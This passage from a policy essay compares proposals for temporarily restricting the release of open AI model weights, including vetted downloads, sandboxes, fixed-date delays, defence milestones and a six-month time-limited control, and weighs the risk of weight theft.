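Several proposals and existing schemes fall between permanent control and immediate release. They differ most in what would end the restriction.

| Approach | What starts the restriction | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Toner's adaptation buffer | A forecast or test that reveals a dangerous capability before open models have it | No fixed condition, but she favours a limited delay |
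| *Beyond the Binary* | The model exceeds a safety threshold, or the developer cannot show that release is safe | Credible evidence that release is safe |
| Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 | The developer finds strong cyber ability in its own tests | A date two weeks later |
| Anthropic's access tiers | The company decides that a model's cyber abilities need extra safeguards | No end for the general public, though individual users can qualify |
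| A defence milestone | The model exceeds a stated level of ability | A defence reaches a stated standard |

*Beyond the Binary* would leave most models open. AI safety institutes would set thresholds for specific threats, and a developer would make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its model stayed within them. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let vetted researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Others could use the model in a "sandbox", where they could experiment without handling the weights.

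Vetted downloads carry a risk of theft that grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient has a 1% chance a year of having the weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 39% with 50 recipients and 87% with 200. The sandbox avoids this danger but has the same drawbacks for users as hosted-only access.

Under the proposal, governments should also fund defences, which must "reinforce, not replace" the governance of AI. But better defences would not automatically lead to a model's release. The evidence of safety could come from sturdier safeguards or new ways of tracing misuse, and under the proposal's terms some models may never qualify. The proposal could therefore lead to the indefinite restriction that Toner opposes, especially if officials face more blame for a disaster than for withholding a useful model.

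A fixed date prevents this. Developers know when they can publish, and defenders know how long they have. But the date arrives whether or not the defences are ready. A milestone solves that problem, but the government may never reach it.

A time-limited control could combine restriction with defensive investment. It might expire after six months unless officials named an unfinished defence and showed that it would be ready within a single six-month extension. This would allow an extension for a software repair that needs eight months in total, but not for hospital equipment that needs two years. The rule would work only while no other developer published a comparable model. It would also suit cyber defence better than biology, because cleaning the air in most buildings could take a decade. Officials worried about a pandemic would have to allow the model's release before that work was finished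 or keep a restriction that was no longer temporary.
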